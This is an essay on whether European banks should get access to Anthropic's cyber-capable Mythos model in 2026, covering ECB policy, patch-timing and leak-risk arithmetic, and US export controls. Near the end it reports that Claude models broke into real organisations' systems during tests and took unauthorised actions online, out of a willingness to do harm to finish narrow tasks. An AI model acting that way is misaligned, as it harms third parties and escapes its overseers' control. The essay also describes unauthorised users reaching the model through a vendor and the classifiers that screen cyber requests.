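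Banks also compete with firms outside banking. Kelly mentions credit unions and issuers of stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a steady value. Apple and Google, both launch partners in Project Glasswing, offer payment services. A payments company without Mythos could therefore make the same complaint as a European bank, and so could an insurer or a carmaker whose rival had access. Competition gives no reason to put banks ahead of these other firms. To justify that, Nagel would have to argue from financial stability, on the grounds that a failing bank can harm everyone else.

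## Does a bank need the model itself to defend its systems?

Nagel argued for access on grounds of competition. His colleague Michael Theurer made the security argument. He complained in a Reuters interview of 29 April, reported by Canepa, that banks could not test their systems without Mythos.

Theurer wanted the European Commission and European governments to make an official request to Anthropic, or rather to the United States. Becker's *Bundesbankvorstand Theurer* quotes him in German asking the Americans to share the technology and saying he also wants Europe to benefit from the findings. These are separate requests, because an American bank could pass on its findings without any European bank running the model. Theurer's point about testing supports only the request for the model, because someone has to search a system before there are any findings about it.

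Theurer said it was the banks' job to protect themselves, but he did not explain why they might come to depend on the state. He probably meant that if only governments can obtain such a model, a bank has to go through its government to get its systems tested. Direct access would not end that dependence, because the American government can interfere with that access. In June it ordered Anthropic to switch off two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for foreign users, and it let selected users back only about three weeks later, according to Reuters' *EZB*.

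### What direct access adds

Direct access most clearly helps a bank defend software it has written itself, such as the system that releases its payments. The bank's staff can have the model work through the source code file by file, as Anthropic's researchers did with OpenBSD.

A bank with the model could also use it to check its configurations, the settings that decide which machines can connect to each other, who can log in and which services can be reached from the internet. A bank can install every patch and still be open to attack because an administrator once created a test account with wide permissions and forgot to delete it. The supplier has nothing to fix in that case, because its software is working as designed.

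The model can also look for minor flaws that combine into a serious attack. Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, said in *Market fragmentation is banks' real constraint* (2026), an ECB interview of 13 May, that combining such flaws used to take teams of experts several days. For example, one flaw might reveal the names of a bank's users, another might allow unlimited guesses at a password, and one of those users might have more permissions than the job requires. Whether an attacker can combine these flaws depends on how the bank has built its network, so the bank cannot find out from a list of another bank's flaws.

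It is hard to say how much the American banks gained in these ways, because none appears to have said how many of the weaknesses it was fixing in May were in its own code or settings and how many were in products other banks also use. If most were in shared products, European banks would have received many of the same fixes from their suppliers.

### The ECB's answer

Elderson called the model a game-changer and said it was unfortunate that euro area banks could not use it. But he told them that "lack of access is not an excuse for inaction" and that the lack of access made action more urgent, because similar abilities would spread, probably soon.

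He asked banks to search harder for vulnerabilities with the AI tools they already had, and to fix even minor ones right away instead of in a later round of updates. He wanted them to prepare for attacks on other infrastructure they depend on. He also suggested watching how priorities shifted at banks that had Mythos. For example, if several American banks suddenly started replacing the same kind of system, a European bank could guess that something was wrong with it.

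Theurer's and Elderson's views are compatible, because Elderson was talking about what banks must do in any case and Theurer about something they could not do. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on IT risk in finance, requires banks to manage that risk and test their systems whether or not they can buy access to Mythos. A bank could do everything on Elderson's list and still miss a flaw in its payment system that Mythos would have found.

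The ECB called banks to a meeting on Tuesday 26 May. According to The Next Web's *The ECB is convening banks to fix the cybersecurity flaws*, the ECB planned to warn them about Mythos and similar models, and to ask American banks with access to share what they had learned with European ones. By then, members of Project Glasswing were free to share findings outside the programme. It is not publicly known whether the American banks agreed or how much they shared.

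Ahead of the meeting, Elderson told the Financial Times that someone with a model like Mythos can now reverse-engineer a patch in about 30 minutes, compared with several weeks before, according to ActuIA's *AI & Banks*, which cites the interview at second hand. That speed explains much of the ECB's emphasis on patching.

### A known flaw and a 14-day wait

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that watches for risks to the financial system as a whole, warns in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) that every patch can be reverse-engineered. To do this, an attacker compares the program before and after the update, looks for the flaw in the lines that changed, and writes an exploit for the old version.

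A simple calculation gives the time during which a bank is exposed. If both clocks start when the supplier releases the patch, then

exposure = time to install the patch − time to build an exploit,

or zero if the bank finishes first.

Suppose a bank takes 14 days to install a patch. If an attacker needs three weeks to build an exploit, the bank finishes patching a week before the exploit is ready. If the attacker needs 30 minutes, the bank is exposed for all but the first 30 minutes of those 14 days. The table gives the exposure for other patching and exploit-building times.

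| Time to install | Exploit takes 3 weeks | Exploit takes 1 day | Exploit takes 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | None | 13 days | 13 days 23.5 hours |
| 2 days | None | 1 day | 1 day 23.5 hours |
| 6 hours | None | None | 5.5 hours |

A bank that takes 14 days to install a patch is exposed for the same length of time whether or not it has Mythos, and cutting the installation time to two days removes 12 days of exposure in either case. The conclusion doesn't depend much on Elderson's figure. The ESRB's estimate is less precise, at significantly less than a day, but even a full day would leave a bank that takes 14 days exposed for 13 of them.

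An attack is possible during these periods, but not certain. The attacker needs a capable model and must be able to reach the unpatched machine. Before installing a patch, a bank can therefore reduce the danger by disconnecting the machine from the internet or blocking the kind of traffic the exploit needs.

Installing everything within six hours would leave little time for testing. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, and the ESRB cites estimates that it cost the 500 largest American companies more than $5 billion. The ESRB also warns of "unpatchable time windows", when nobody could develop, test and install a fix in a critical system before an attacker had a working exploit. During those windows, a bank would have to rely on its other defences.

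How long a bank takes to fix its systems depends on the number of patches as well as the time each one takes. If 60 urgent patches arrive at once and a bank can test and install 20 a week, the last will wait three weeks. If the bank then runs Mythos on its own systems and finds another 40 urgent flaws, the queue grows to five weeks, unless the bank hires more people. The bank is better off knowing about those 40 flaws, since it was already exposed to them, but knowing about them doesn't help it repair them any faster.

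Direct access could still help with the queue, because the bank could use the model to check which of the 60 flaws an attacker could reach in its network. If only 15 are reachable, the bank can deal with all of them in the first week. But this sorting is hard to reconcile with Elderson's advice to treat minor flaws as urgent, because a flaw that looks unreachable today may become reachable in combination with another. The bank would also have to repeat the check as its systems changed.

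### An unknown flaw in the bank's own code

Fast patching doesn't help with a flaw that nobody has found. In another hypothetical case, a bank wrote its own payment program 15 years ago, and the program contains a serious flaw. An attacker has stolen a copy of the code and will have a working exploit on day 60. Once the bank knows about the flaw, it needs 20 days to write and test a repair.

If the bank has Mythos and finds the flaw on day 10, it finishes the repair on day 30, a month before the attacker is ready. If it has no such model and relies on a yearly security test that finds the flaw on day 180, it finishes the repair on day 200 and is exposed for 140 days. Theurer was worried about this second case, and little of the ECB's advice on patching would help with it.

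But the bank does not need the best model available, because it only has to find the flaw by day 40 to complete the repair before day 60. A weaker model that found the flaw on day 35 would protect the bank as well as Mythos would, but one that took until day 50 would leave it exposed for ten days.

The argument for direct access is therefore strongest while banks have no other tool that is good enough, which was roughly the position of large European banks in April. Even then, the Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) predicted that several tools with advanced capabilities would appear and come into wide use. As such tools spread, more attackers can find flaws quickly, so banks have more need to search their own code but depend less on Mythos to do it.

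### The plans due on 31 October

Buch sent her letter of 7 July to 110 banks, according to OODA Loop's *Top banking watchdogs issue stark warning over AI-driven cyber attacks*. She asked each bank for an action plan by 31 October, setting out what it would do and by when, who was responsible and what resources it would use. The ECB's supervisory teams would discuss the plans with the banks, compare them across the sector and pass on the conclusions.

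The letter does not mention Mythos. Buch described the danger as a long-term shift rather than "a risk tied to any single tool". She treated AI-based searches for vulnerabilities as an optional addition to ordinary ones, provided the bank first assessed their risks and kept people in charge.

Much of what she asked for would also help against an unknown flaw, because it does not require the bank to know which flaw the intruder used. She told banks to assume intruders would get past their outer defences, to monitor their networks and logs for signs of intrusion, and to practise recovering from fast, large-scale attacks. In the payment example, good monitoring might have caught the thief copying the code, and tested backups would limit the damage if the attack succeeded. These measures make it less dangerous for a bank to lack the model, though finding the flaw first would be better.

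Buch also wanted banks to promptly address weaknesses that supervisors had already found in inspections and in a 2024 test of how well banks could cope with a cyberattack. To free up staff, she postponed the ECB's annual IT questionnaire from September to February 2027 and offered to consider changes to other supervisory work case by case.

Banks already had many known weaknesses to fix. Walker (2026) reports in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* that the ECB's latest annual review found deficiencies at 92% of lenders, and that nearly three-quarters received poor scores. BaFin said in July that its inspections still found considerable weaknesses in many institutions' IT. A bank that is struggling to fix the problems its supervisor has already listed will benefit less from a model that finds more. But supervisors often look at procedures, such as whether a bank has a complete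 inventory of its machines, so a bank can't learn from their findings how many flaws are hidden in its code.

European authorities wanted access to the models as well as better defences. The ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), adopted in June and published on the same day as Buch's letter, called for measures to give the EU and its member states "adequate and proportionate access" to new models of this kind. The ESRB argued that limiting access to some types of institution or some countries would fragment the EU's single market in finance. Nagel's argument was similar, but the ESRB also based its case on financial stability.

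The euro area's significant banks, including the Greek ones, appear to have met the deadline. Newmoney's *Τράπεζες* reports that the ECB's supervisors had received their answers by 3 November. The Greek site lists ten changes under way, including more frequent searches for flaws, faster repairs, closer checks on suppliers and the use of AI for defence. The list follows Buch's letter closely, so it is better evidence of what the ECB wanted than of what any bank had achieved.

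Buch told the European Parliament on 1 December that cyberattacks on euro area banks had risen sharply over the past year, and that the ECB would share good practices once it had finished reviewing the plans, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *مسؤولة في «المركزي الأوروبي» تحذِّر من تصاعد الهجمات السيبرانية على بنوك المنطقة* reports. She said the requirements for good security had not really changed, but the attacks had become faster and more severe. No figures seem to have come out on whether banks are installing patches any faster, which would be the best test of the ECB's approach.

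Malicious acts made up a fairly small share of major cyber incidents at euro area banks from the start of 2025 to September 2026, and most had little impact, according to Income Magazine's *BCE*, which summarises the ECB's November report on financial stability. This fits Buch's account if most of the additional attacks failed or did little harm. About a third of cyber incidents started at suppliers, which gives some support to the ECB's attention to them. But the data cover only a few months in which attackers might have had comparable models, so they are a poor guide to the next few years.

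### Substitutes for direct access

Patches from suppliers are the most useful substitute for access to the model, since every customer gets them. In its November report, the ECB said that large suppliers often have privileged access to the most advanced models and know how to use them. A bank that outsources more of its IT to such a supplier may become safer without using the model itself, but it also becomes more dependent on that supplier, which is probably headquartered outside the EU.

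Findings from American banks would have been most useful in the spring. A warning about a flaw in a widely used product lets other banks protect themselves before the patch arrives. But sharing the finding early also means that more people know about an unfixed flaw, and any of them could leak it. A flaw that an American bank finds in its own code is of little direct use to anyone else, and at best shows other banks what kinds of mistakes to look for.

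Anthropic also agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the large economies. Palyekar and Ersen, in *Anthropic informiert Bankenaufseher über Risiken für Finanzsystem*, cite a Financial Times report that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, had suggested the briefing. It was to cover weaknesses that Mythos had found in banks' IT systems, and central bankers and finance ministries were to take part. Such a briefing can help supervisors decide what to ask banks about, but Deutsche Bank could not learn from it whether its own payment software is safe.

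The European Commission was also discussing with Anthropic whether companies and banks could have their systems tested for the flaws that Mythos finds. Economy commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis confirmed the talks on 4 May, but they had stalled by mid-May, according to The Next Web. Such testing would have met most of Theurer's concern without giving any bank the model. But each bank would have had to let outsiders examine its most sensitive code, and would have needed a new test whenever it made a large change.

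Other models are the closest substitute for direct access to Mythos, because a bank's staff can run them on the bank's own code. OpenAI had promised GPT-5.5 to dozens of organisations in the EU, according to CPO Magazine, and the French company Mistral was discussing a security model with European banks. Mistral already had HSBC and BNP Paribas as customers, but the model was unfinished and had no release date. By the autumn, financial institutions were using some of the most advanced AI models to look for weaknesses in their systems, according to Cyprus Mail's *Banks face growing cyber risks as AI and financial links raise concerns* (2026), which summarises a European Banking Authority report.

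Nagel asked for all relevant institutions to have access to "such technology" to avoid competitive distortions. He had also said that identifying risks early was crucial. The substitutes meet different parts of these aims.

| Substitute | Flaws it can help with | What it gives Nagel |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' patches | Those in bought and open-source software | No access, but equal treatment for shared software |
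| Findings from American banks | Those in shared products, and common types of mistake | No access, but a smaller distortion if banks share promptly |
| Briefing of the FSB | General patterns that supervisors can pass on | Earlier identification of risks |
| Tests by an outside body | Those in the bank's own code and settings, at the time of the test | No access, but much of the security benefit |
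| Another capable model | Those in the bank's own code and settings, whenever the bank chooses | Access to "such technology", if the model is comparable |

Only another model could meet the whole demand, and only if every relevant institution could get it. Patches, shared findings and briefings together would still leave the gap that Theurer described for the bank's own code. Theurer's argument was much weaker for a bank that had a comparable model by the summer.

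### Whether small banks could use the model

For a small bank, the price of running the model may not be the main obstacle. The search that found the old flaw in OpenBSD cost Anthropic less than $20,000, which even a small bank could afford. Checking the results and making repairs is harder. If a search produces 300 reports and each takes half a day to check, one engineer would need 150 working days, or about seven months. Better screening by the model would shorten this, but the bank would still need someone able to judge the remaining reports and make the repairs.

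The ESRB points out that some costs of defence, such as licences, specialist staff and dealing with regulators, do not shrink with the size of the bank. They therefore weigh more heavily on small banks. Boris Vujčić, the ECB's vice-president, said in November that financial institutions might face higher costs and tighter restrictions in using AI for defence, which could favour attackers at least in the short run, according to AWP's *EZB-Vize warnt vor wachsenden Cyberrisiken durch KI*.

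Many small banks buy all their software, so they could use Mythos mainly to check their settings and connections. They still need protection. In one of the ESRB's hypothetical scenarios, criminals with advanced models attack small and medium-sized banks because their defences are weaker, and one bank fails. The ESRB also warned that the weakest institution could affect the whole system's stability. Buch's letter went only to the large banks that the ECB supervises directly, so it did not require plans from smaller ones.

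The ESRB suggested that institutions could extend their joint security initiatives to these models. A group of small banks could, for example, pay for one team to run a model, check the results and tell members what to fix. Guidance like that from the banking association's working group could help members decide what to fix first. If "all relevant institutions" means that every small bank should run Mythos itself, Nagel was asking for something many of them could not use well, when a shared team would give them most of the benefit.

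## The case for limiting access

Sewing gave only one reason for limiting access, his worry about "over-generalisation". Anthropic made most of the fuller case, and a security executive, American officials and Christine Lagarde of the ECB added to it. They argued that the model's skill at attack cannot be separated from its skill at defence, and that each additional user increases the risk of the model leaking. A delay would give people time to fix flaws before attackers could search for them. The limits were also meant to be temporary, which makes them easier to accept.

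Most of these people were explaining why the public should not have Mythos, but Nagel never asked for public access. Their reasons count against his proposal only if they also apply to a large, supervised bank.

### What Lagarde and Anthropic said

Lagarde discussed Mythos on Bloomberg Television on 14 April, according to The Star's *Mythos AI sparks fear and confusion among global finance elite* (2026). She called Anthropic a good example of a "responsible company" that had seen how useful its model could be but had also seen that "if it falls in the wrong hands, it could be really bad", as quoted in The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). Investor.bg, a Bulgarian news site that carried a Bloomberg story on the interview, reported that she praised the company for restricting the release until it had considered safeguards.

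Lagarde approved of Anthropic's caution but, in the words quoted, did not say which institutions should have the model. She also said that no governance framework existed for such matters and that "we need to work on that". This qualifies her praise, because without one Europe was relying on an American company's good judgement. Andrew Bailey of the Bank of England was unsure when to write the rules. He told reporters that acting too early could distort the technology's development and acting too late could let things get out of control.

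Anthropic limited access because of the unpatched flaws and the model's skill at exploiting them, but also because it could not yet reliably prevent misuse. In its April announcement, the company said it still needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and that it would first try them on a less risky model. On 22 May it wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos.

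### Dual use

Dual use means that the same ability serves defence and attack. Suppose a bank employee gives Mythos the code of the bank's login system and asks it to find a flaw and write a working exploit to prove the flaw is real. A thief who has stolen the code could make the same request in the same words. A filter that checks only the request cannot distinguish between them, because the difference is who owns the system. Blocking both requests would also stop the bank from using the tool.

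Anthropic faced this problem with its publicly available models. It set up a Cyber Verification Program, which relies on knowing who the user is and lets security professionals do legitimate work without some of the usual safeguards.

Restricting access to honest users removes only part of the danger. An honest bank can still have careless employees, contractors with their own logins, and passwords that someone can steal. A bank that has searched its systems with Mythos also holds a list of its own flaws, perhaps with exploits attached, and that list would be as useful to a thief as the model itself.

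However, dual use alone is a weak reason to withhold a tool, and Anthropic's researchers did not treat it as sufficient. Carlini and colleagues compare Mythos with fuzzers, programs that feed software huge amounts of random input to find crashes. When fuzzers were first used at scale, some people feared they would help attackers find flaws faster. They did, but fuzzers are now an essential part of defence. By that analogy, the case for limits lasts only until defenders catch up. The comparison arguably supports Nagel more than Sewing, since fuzzers became so useful to defenders partly because anyone could use them for free.

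Some critics doubted that Mythos was special enough to need limits. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that it was "just not true" that the model was better than others at finding vulnerabilities, and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". Altman's opinion counts for less because he runs Anthropic's main competitor.

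If Schneier is right, the limits protect the public from very little, but the excluded banks also lose very little. His objection is about finding flaws, though, and Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to exploit them. The evidence for a large jump in that ability is better, and includes the Firefox experiment and the British institute's simulated attack.

### The unauthorised access

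On the evening of 21 April, after Nagel had spoken in Rome, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) that a handful of outsiders in a private online forum had been using Mythos for two weeks, since the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Their evidence included screenshots and a live demonstration (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

One member of the group that accessed Mythos without authorization worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that helps train AI models. The group used Mythos regularly, though not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

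Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Mythos through an outside vendor's environment. It had found no breach beyond that environment and no compromise of its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*.

David Lindner, chief information security officer of the software company Contrast Security, was not surprised. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the selected companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. "The more they add to this elite group," he said, the more likely it was that the wrong person would get the model. Lindner also said that if a random forum could break in, China must have done so already, but he offered no evidence.

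Lindner's reasoning about numbers is sound, but this incident is a poor example of it. The group came in through one of Anthropic's vendors, and no bank or other member of Project Glasswing is reported to have been at fault, so adding Deutsche Bank to the programme would not have made this leak more likely. The incident is better evidence that Anthropic could not fully control access even when it was limited to a small group, which is a reason for it to secure its vendors before adding anyone.

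The group also used the model without, as far as anyone has reported, obtaining a copy of it. Anthropic can cut off a stolen login, whereas someone who copied the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, could run it indefinitely. Glasswing members reach Mythos through Anthropic's service or a cloud provider's, so a careless bank would be more likely to leak a login than the weights. But Anthropic has to notice an intruder before it can act, and Bloomberg reported that the forum group still had access after two weeks.

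### The White House's objection

In late April Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, which would have raised the total from about 50 to 120. The Trump administration opposed the plan, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access*, a news agency story based on a Wall Street Journal report.

Officials objected because they were concerned about security and feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve 120 organisations without hindering the government's own use of the model. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that the National Security Agency was one of the agencies using it. In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, an Anthropic spokesperson replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was discussing additional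 members with the government.

The objection about computing power has little to do with safety. It would apply equally to a harmless model that the government wanted to use without delays, and building more data centres would resolve it. A European bank had no reason to find it persuasive. Outsiders cannot easily tell who was right about Anthropic's capacity, since the company had a commercial interest in appearing able to serve more customers and officials had an interest in keeping their priority access.

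The security objection fits Lindner's argument, but the reports do not specify what officials thought would go wrong or which of the 70 organisations worried them. Anthropic, which knew the model best and had the most to lose from a scandal, thought 120 organisations were acceptable. So supporters of limited access disagreed about where to set the limit.

The risk that officials saw is not necessarily a reason to refuse access. *AI’s Cyber Threat Demands a European Response*, from IEP@BU, a policy institute at Bocconi University in Milan, warns that wider circulation makes the software more likely to fall into the wrong hands. Yet it calls the prospect of access for allied countries encouraging, because access would let them check their systems.

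### How leak risk grows with the group

A simple calculation shows how much the size of the group could matter. Assume that each organisation has a 1% chance of leaking access in a year, and that a leak at one does not make a leak at another more or less likely. Each organisation then has a 99% chance of getting through the year without a leak. For *n* organisations,

chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

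The result is about 39% with 50 organisations and about 70% with 120. The 1% figure is invented, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Yearly chance of a leak at each organisation | At least one leak among 50 | At least one leak among 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 11% |
| 1% | 39% | 70% |
| 5% | 92% | Over 99% |

Limiting the group helps most when organisations are neither very secure nor very insecure. If they are very secure, a larger group is still fairly safe. If they are very insecure, a leak is almost certain even with 50, and keeping the other 70 out achieves little. The risk also depends on how long a leak could do serious harm. If that is only the first three months, before attackers have comparable models, the 1% assumption gives about a 12% chance of a leak in that time with 50 organisations and 26% with 120.

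The formula uses the same risk for every organisation, but a large bank may guard its logins better than a small software company. If the 70 newcomers were banks with a yearly risk of 0.2% each, the chance of a leak would rise from 39% to only about 47%. The banks' actual risk may be higher, given the IT weaknesses that the ECB found at most of them.

Leaks are also unlikely to be independent. Many organisations use the same suppliers, so one break-in could expose several of them at once. The calculation leaves out Anthropic's own vendors, although the known leak came through one of them. It also treats a leak to a few curious forum users as equal to a leak to a criminal gang.

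Its biggest omission is the harm that defenders prevent by using the model. Suppose the first leak would cause €10 billion of damage and later ones would add nothing. Under the 1% assumption, the 70 newcomers raise the chance of a leak by about 31 percentage points, so they add about €3.1 billion of expected damage, or €44 million each. Letting them in is worthwhile if the average newcomer prevents more than €44 million of damage a year by using Mythos. A big bank with a lot of its own code might manage that, but a small one probably would not.

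Nobody has published good figures for either side of this comparison. Anthropic reports that Mythos helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email and made fake phone calls. That is a real benefit, but one case shows little about how much harm the model prevents in a year.

### Time to patch

Anthropic's public record of flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read, shows how many maintainers fixed during the head start. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities and knew of 97 patches, according to a post on Openwall (2026), an open-source security site. By 2 November, Anthropic's (2026) dashboard listed 5,087 reported and 629 patched.

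The share of reports with a patch rose from 6% to 12%, but the number without one roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Not all of these are real vulnerabilities, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an independent check. The company may also have missed some unannounced patches. Even so, maintainers were far from clearing the list after more than six months of limited release.

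Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, was harsher. He counted 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, only 15 of them added since September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program cURL, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed as low severity.

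People could not patch flaws as fast as they were reported. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. If another 70 organisations had searched the same open-source programs, they could have added to a backlog that was already too long, an argument that supporters of limits seldom made.

A bank searching its own code would not lengthen that queue, because its own staff would make the repairs. Organisations in that position moved much faster. Customers of Anthropic's scanning tool Claude Security used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and Anthropic attributed the speed largely to customers fixing their own code.

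The argument for delay is weaker for banks, because a bank that repairs its own payment system does not endanger anyone else's unpatched software unless the model or the bank's findings leak. The head start also helped the organisations inside the programme most, since only they could use Mythos to search their own code.

### Harm from authorised use

An honest user with good security can still do damage if the model does something the user did not intend. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests. One was Mythos 5, a later version of Claude Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the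 internet. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

Britain's AI Security Institute reported another incident in August. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 access to the live internet for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions there. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed the incidents on poor operational security and two faults in the models' behaviour. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model reasons its way to a conclusion that suits its task. The other was a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

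These incidents are a limited guide to what would happen at a bank. The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, and Anthropic found the first three cases in a review of about 141,000 test runs, so they were rare. But a bank may want a model to probe live systems that connect to suppliers and other banks, where a mistake could spread.

A bank might also be slow to notice an incident. Members of Congress complained in a letter published by Rep. Casar's office that, by Anthropic's own account, the earliest of the first three incidents happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. If the company that built the model missed an incident for that long, a medium-sized bank could easily miss one too.

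Nagel had introduced Mythos with a warning about AI agents that behave harmfully, and these cases support that warning. They also weaken his call for wide access, because every new user adds another chance of such an accident. But the risk was the same at JPMorgan as at Deutsche Bank, so it cannot justify giving the model to one and refusing it to the other. It better supports conditions of use, such as running the model on an isolated copy of the bank's systems and having a person approve any action outside that copy.

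### What vetting can do

Supporters of wider access can reply that banks are unusually easy to vet. Supervisors already inspect their IT and check whether their senior managers are fit for the job, and they can punish banks for failures. Anthropic could ask a bank to name the employees who will use the model, log their work and report any incident. A supervisor could then check that the bank complied, which nobody does for most software companies.

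Vetting is better at excluding bad organisations than at stopping a bad employee in a good one. Monitoring can help stop such an employee. In September Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combine automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*. Under zero data retention, Anthropic does not keep what a customer sends to the model. Banks have good reason to want this, because their requests could reveal their code and its weaknesses.

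Such monitoring still faces the dual-use problem, because an employee who plans to sell an exploit may ask for the same things as an honest colleague. It can catch more obvious misuse, such as requests about another company's systems. Supporters of limits could fairly have said in April that these controls were not ready, but that was a reason to build them quickly and admit banks as the controls became available.

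### How long "for now" can last

Sewing may have expected a short wait. The next day, people told Reuters that European banks would soon get Mythos. One said it could happen within days and another said days or weeks, according to FStech's *European banks to get access to Anthropic's Mythos ‘soon’*. If German bankers had heard the same, Sewing gave up very little by accepting the limits.

In April, Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview itself generally available, but eventually wanted users to be able to deploy models of that class safely and at scale. In May, without setting a date, it promised a general release of such models "in the near future", once it had much stronger safeguards. This condition is sensible for a public release, but Anthropic would judge whether its own safeguards were good enough. The condition is also stricter than it should be for giving vetted banks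 access.

Waiting until maintainers had fixed most of the flaws would be a poor rule for deciding when to widen access. The number of unpatched reports was still growing in November, so the rule could have kept banks out for years.

The arrival of rival models is a better test because outsiders can check it. Anthropic predicted that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos. On 16 April, nine days after Mythos appeared, OpenAI announced that it was sharing a specialised security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, with vetted organisations. A restricted rival gives banks another option without giving attackers much. Kimi K3, which anyone could download by July, changed the argument far more. If it was as good at this work as JPMorgan found, attackers no longer needed Mythos to leak from a bank, and withholding Mythos from a bank mainly weakened that bank's defences.

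Developers keep releasing stronger models, however, and each new one may be more dangerous than anything attackers can download, which gives its developer a reason to limit access again. If each release starts with the same few American banks, European banks could always be one model behind, even though each limit is temporary. A developer could avoid this by including comparable banks from several countries in the first group, which would add only a few organisations that could cause a leak.

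## Who got access between April and December 2026

Nagel did not say who should give banks the model. In April that decision seemed to rest with Anthropic, which owned Mythos and chose its users. By the end of June, the company was also waiting for the American government's agreement before giving its newest version to partners abroad. European central bankers could lobby both Anthropic and the American government, but they could not decide who got access.

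### The access that banks expected in April

Anthropic promised Mythos to British banks first. On 16 April Pip White, its head for the UK, Ireland and northern Europe, said on television that they would get it "in the next week", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). On 21 April sources told Reuters that European banks would get Mythos within days or weeks, once Anthropic had checked that it could extend access securely.

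More than five weeks later, euro-area authorities were still preparing. Fabio Panetta, governor of the Bank of Italy, said on 29 May his staff were in touch with Anthropic and other companies ahead of the release of new models to the financial sector, Za reported for Reuters. BNP Paribas, the euro area's largest bank, had meanwhile begun helping Mistral develop a counterpart to Mythos, according to The Next Web's *BNP Paribas works with Mistral on a European answer to Anthropic’s Mythos*.

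Anthropic does not appear to have explained the delay. The most likely cause is the White House's opposition in late April to expanding the group of users, though that may not explain the first missed date, 23 April for the British banks. The security checks may have taken longer than planned. The news on the evening of 21 April that outsiders were already using Mythos probably contributed too.

On 2 June, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations, so a shortage of places was no longer a good explanation for who was left out. The total rose to about 200, well above the 120 that the White House had opposed. The new members were in more than 15 countries and worked in healthcare, power, water, communications and hardware, according to The Star's *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026). Some were government bodies. Anthropic did not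 name the new members, so they could have included a European bank, but its list of industries did not include finance.

### One model in two versions

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to members of Project Glasswing. Both are the same underlying model, and the important difference for a bank is in the cyber safeguards.

Fable 5 has classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor user requests and the model's output. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. The classifiers stop plainly dangerous requests, such as one for a chain of exploits. They also stop ambiguous requests, including searches for vulnerabilities, and some that are probably harmless. Mythos 5 runs without these cyber safeguards.

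A German bank could therefore buy Fable 5 on 9 June and use it to write software. If its engineers asked it to search their payment program for flaws, the reply would probably come from Opus 4.8, which is still useful but is not the tool the American banks had.

Anthropic cut the price of a million tokens from the $25 it had charged for Mythos Preview to $10 for input, and from $125 to $50 for output. Users had to let Anthropic keep their requests and the model's answers for 30 days, a serious condition for a bank submitting its own source code. Anthropic said it would add users "in consultation with the US government" and planned a programme through which security organisations could apply, but it had no clear timeline for the programme, Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A European bank's access therefore depended partly on the US government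 even before the government formally intervened.

### The order of 12 June

Three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department issued an export control directive ordering Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

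The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. The order did not name Mythos Preview, so Glasswing members could presumably go back to it.

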